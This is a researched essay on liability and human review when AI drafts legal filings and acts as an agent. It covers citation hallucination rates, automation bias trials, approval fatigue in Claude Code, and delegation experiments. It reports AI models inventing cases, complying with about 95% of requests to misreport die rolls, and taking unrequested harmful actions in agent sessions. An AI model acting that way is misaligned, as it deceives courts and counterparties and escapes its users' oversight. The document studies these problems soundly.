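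A signature alone doesn't keep AI errors out. According to the R Street Institute, a US think tank, federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey had to withdraw rulings they had signed after litigants pointed out made-up quotations and misstated case outcomes. Judges face few formal consequences for such errors, though, so these cases don't show whether the threat of a penalty works. The threat can reduce errors only if it makes the named person check and the check catches the error.

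### The cheapest checker

The best argument for holding the signer responsible is that the signer can usually check the filing most easily. Economists who study law call such a person the cheapest cost avoider, and argue that a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. The lawyer who signs a brief knows whether AI drafted it and what each cited case is meant to prove. The opponent and the judge's clerk may know neither, and may search several databases before concluding that a case doesn't exist. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) point out in *Who Checks the Citations?* that a filer who skips the check leaves the work to opposing lawyers, clerks and judges.

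A duty to check should also create demand for tools that make checking easier. In a survey of 72 lawyers who use AI, 35% said easier verification of its output would do most to increase their use, and 21% said better accuracy would, according to LawSites' *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025).

The signer is best placed to catch only some errors. The repair firm's owner knows without looking anything up that no inspection took place. But a developer could connect a chatbot to a database of cases once and spare all its users the search, which is a reason to make the developer share the loss from invented cases.

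### A ten-citation brief

Whether a penalty makes checking worthwhile depends on how often the AI invents cases. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT's free default model and looked up the more than 8,000 citations in the responses. They counted a citation as hallucinated if no such case existed or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases. The hallucination rate was about 25% for the early GPT-3.5 models and 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model of mid-2024, but 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025.

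Suppose a lawyer's brief has ten citations. Looking up each one takes five minutes, and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, so checking the brief costs $250. The fine for a brief with invented cases is $3,000, the median in the US cases where a lawyer had to pay. If each citation is equally likely to be wrong, the figures are:

| Invented citations | Chance that the brief has at least one | Average fine if courts always notice | Checking pays if the chance of a fine for a bad brief is above |
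|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 94% | $2,831 | 9% |
| 6.57% | 49% | $1,480 | 17% |
| 1.23% | 12% | $349 | 72% |

At the GPT-5.1 rate, a lawyer who expects a fine for one bad brief in three saves money by checking. At the mid-2024 rate, the same lawyer saves money by not checking, even though one brief in nine would contain an invented case. A better tool can therefore weaken the signer's reason to check. If the opponent and a clerk each have to do the $250 check instead, it costs them $500 in total.

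Making the lawyer pay the opponent's legal fees corrects some of this. If the total bill were $10,000, checking would be worth its cost at the lowest error rate once the chance of having to pay the bill passed 21%. Cheaper checking has a larger effect. A program that cut the cost of checking to $10 a brief would be worth using, even with only the $3,000 fine, if the chance of a fine were above 3%.

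The cost of checking looks harder to justify for errors that a lookup can't find. Reading ten opinions for half an hour each would cost $1,500, slightly more than the average fine at the GPT-5.1 rate, even if courts noticed every invented case. Reading would also catch misquotations and misused cases, which Liu and colleagues did not count, so its real value is higher. Still, a lawyer who thinks only about fines has good reason to confirm that the cases exist but little reason to read them.

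The example leaves out embarrassment, professional discipline and harm to the client, which probably matter more than $3,000 to most lawyers. It also treats errors as independent. If they cluster, fewer briefs will contain one, so the average fine per brief will be lower. The repair firm's owner might get only a warning and no fine for a first offence. The owner has a better reason to check, which is that a fake case can't help them win.

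The output of specialist legal AI tools still needs checking. Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free*, found that the AI research tools of LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated in between 17% and 33% of their answers to research questions. They tested early versions of the tools, and these rates are per answer, so they are not comparable with the rates per citation above.

Later results for other tools were much better. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI gave 200 US legal research questions to ChatGPT and three legal products, none from the market leaders (Legal IT Insider, *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*). All four scored within four points of each other and outperformed lawyers researching by hand (LawSites, *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*, 2025). A human reviewer may therefore be worse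 than the tool at answering the question, and adds most by checking the answer against the sources.

### The moral crumple zone

Some of the people who could be named have little power to prevent the error. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation, even though that person had only limited control over the technology.

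One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew misunderstood what was happening. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and replacement of the tubes had begun, but not yet on this aircraft.

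US rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft. Under the certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a set time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, then on paper only the pilot can have failed. Yet people are bad at taking over suddenly after watching for a long time, because their attention drifts and their skills fade.

Elish found a similar pattern in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and early reports blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and managers had tolerated a recurring blockage for weeks.

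Elish writes about public blame, not legal liability, and accepts that automation has made flying much safer. Operators are also not always blamed when a system fails. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, blame went to the manufacturer because the technicians could not have known that anything was wrong.

A lawyer with a ten-citation brief is in a much better position than the pilots were, because the lawyer has days to act and can look up the cases. The concept fits better when a company pays a junior employee to approve hundreds of an AI agent's messages a day. The company would then have a named human for every message, and its managers and the agent's developer would have less reason to fix the system that produced the errors. Courts can avoid this by asking what the signer could do, as the judge in *Lexos* did when she did not fine the junior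 lawyer whose superiors had limited what he could change.

### Do people notice when an AI is wrong?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. About 70% of the participants chose to look at the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

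Experience reduces the errors people make when an AI suggestion is wrong, but does not eliminate them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

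Neither experiment attached a penalty to mistakes, so they can't show how a fine would change people's behaviour. Shaw and Nave (2026) come closer to showing this in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. In three experiments with 1,372 people, they let participants consult an AI assistant on reasoning problems and secretly controlled whether it was right. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without an assistant when the AI was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Participants also became more confident, even after errors. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender" (Wharton Executive Education, 2026).

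In the third experiment, with 450 people, half could earn 20 cents for a correct answer and were told immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, while the others rejected 20%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Even with incentives and feedback, people failed to reject more than half of the wrong answers.

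A lawyer's licence is worth far more than 20 cents, so a sanction might have a stronger effect. But lawyers rarely get feedback, because a fake citation that nobody notices looks just like a good one. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that psychology students' reliance on an assistant's advice changed with experience when they received feedback after each conversation, but showed no systematic change over repeated trials without it.

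Another finding matters for official forms, where the honest answer is sometimes "I don't know." In the five experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could decline to answer a question. Those with access to AI advice, which was usually wrong, almost stopped declining. When they weren't paid for accuracy, they were right about a third as often as people without AI. Paying for accuracy helped only partly.

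Telling reviewers to be more sceptical may not help either. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode the AI's advice in 30.5% of trials, and the advice was right in about two-thirds of those cases. Richer ways of presenting the advice changed how often people agreed with it, but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad.

The main evidence that human supervision does reduce errors comes from a randomised trial with heart specialists. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of an AI system's responses. Cardiologists supervising the system usually identified its hallucinations, and together they made fewer errors overall. In one case, the system described a feature that was not on the patient's heart scan, which a doctor could discover by checking the record.

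That may explain much of the difference between the results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another medical review, notes that people defer to AI more when its answer is harder to verify. Most participants in these experiments had to judge an answer by thinking about it, whereas a lawyer can look up a case. Human review should therefore catch invented cases fairly well, and plausible misreadings of real cases much less well.

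### What people do when an agent asks for approval

People soon tire of reviewing an AI agent's many small actions. Anthropic studied how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, which at the time asked by default for approval of each action. New users switched to approving everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to Anthropic's text as reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). They seem to move from approving each action to watching the agent and intervening. This is reasonable for code, which a programmer can usually undo, but riskier for a court filing or a settlement.

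Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users who keep permission prompts on approve 97% of them. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

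The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. But real sessions showed a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

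If the repair firm's owner approved every step, there would be a record of each approval. This would make the owner easier to blame for the $9,000 settlement, but would not make the settlement much less likely.

### Vague instructions and dishonesty

A named human may also prefer not to know how the agent gets its results. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this with a die-roll task in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants privately saw ten rolls and earned the number they reported for each roll in US cents, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a machine to report for them in one of three ways.

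| Who reported, and how participants instructed the machine | Share of participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| Participants reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| They told the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| They chose one of three sets of example reports to train it | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

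The first study had 597 participants. A second, with 801, let people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and the results were nearly the same. The 15% figure reflects a somewhat harsh standard, because the researchers counted anyone who moved the dial away from full accuracy as cheating at least partly. But their main findings also held when they compared the numbers reported. The likely explanation is that the dial let people profit from a lie without having to spell it out.

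When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about 25% asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as among those who had to state exact rules. Köbis and colleagues found a larger difference between human agents and AI models in how often they complied. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, although they earned money for complying. AI models carried out about 95% in the die-roll task and 60% in a game about declaring income for tax. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the user's instructions reduced cheating more than a general reminder about honesty.

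Telling an AI agent only to "win" a lawsuit or "get it approved" is like setting the dial, because the user chooses a goal and leaves open whether honesty matters. The experiments don't show that such an agent will invent an inspection, but they suggest that some users will choose vague instructions because these leave room for an invented one. The law on false statements may add to the temptation, since a person who doesn't know about a lie usually commits no crime. A form that made the owner personally confirm the date of the inspection would remove that excuse. Köbis and colleagues similarly recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy for users to claim ignorance, and always giving people the option to do the task themselves.

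### Can better design make review work?

Approval requests might work better if they were rare and concerned only steps with serious consequences, as Singapore's framework suggests. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, but only 3% of its individual requests. Some users probably rejected a plan because they changed their minds, not because they caught an error, but the rejections show that people read plans. Fewer prompts would not be enough, because even early in a session the paid testers missed more than 80% of the dangerous commands, so each request also has to show the reviewer what to check.

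There is some evidence that this can work in legal settings. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an AI assistant built to help courts review requests for default judgment, which a plaintiff makes when the defendant hasn't responded. The assistant flags possible defects and quotes the passages in the case file that support each finding. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those who used it were 5.6% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. Reviewers can check a quotation against the file, but an explanation written by the AI may give them nothing to verify, and the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that such explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong answers.

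Automatic citation checks have been tested most directly. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs, added some AI-written case summaries, and asked AI agents with search tools to find the mistakes. The agent that used GPT-5 caught 84.4% of them. If it did as well on the ten-citation brief, the chance that an invented case survives would fall from 49% to about 10%. It found 83% of misrepresented cases but only 53% of wrong page numbers. Free databases often lack page numbers.

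False alarms are the larger problem. Only 41% of the passages the GPT-5 agent flagged were wrong. Claude Code, using Opus 4.8, was right in 76% of the cases it flagged but caught only 63% of the errors. Newer models may do better on both measures. If most warnings are false, though, lawyers could start ignoring them, as users do with permission prompts.

Some false alarms come from gaps in free databases. In the test, CourtListener, a free collection of US court opinions, returned no result for 132 genuine citations, and one weaker model wrongly flagged two-thirds of them. People without lawyers depend most on such databases. Canada has a free national collection of judgments, and a tribunal there has described checking a case as "a simple search". A similar collection in the US might prevent more errors by self-represented litigants than larger fines would.

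Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of spending limits on AI agents in formal proceedings. Such limits work even when the owner is tired, but they can't stop an email that accepts a settlement. The repair firm's email system would therefore have to hold any message that might create a debt until the owner had seen the amount. That might mean one or two requests a month, few enough for the owner to read each one.
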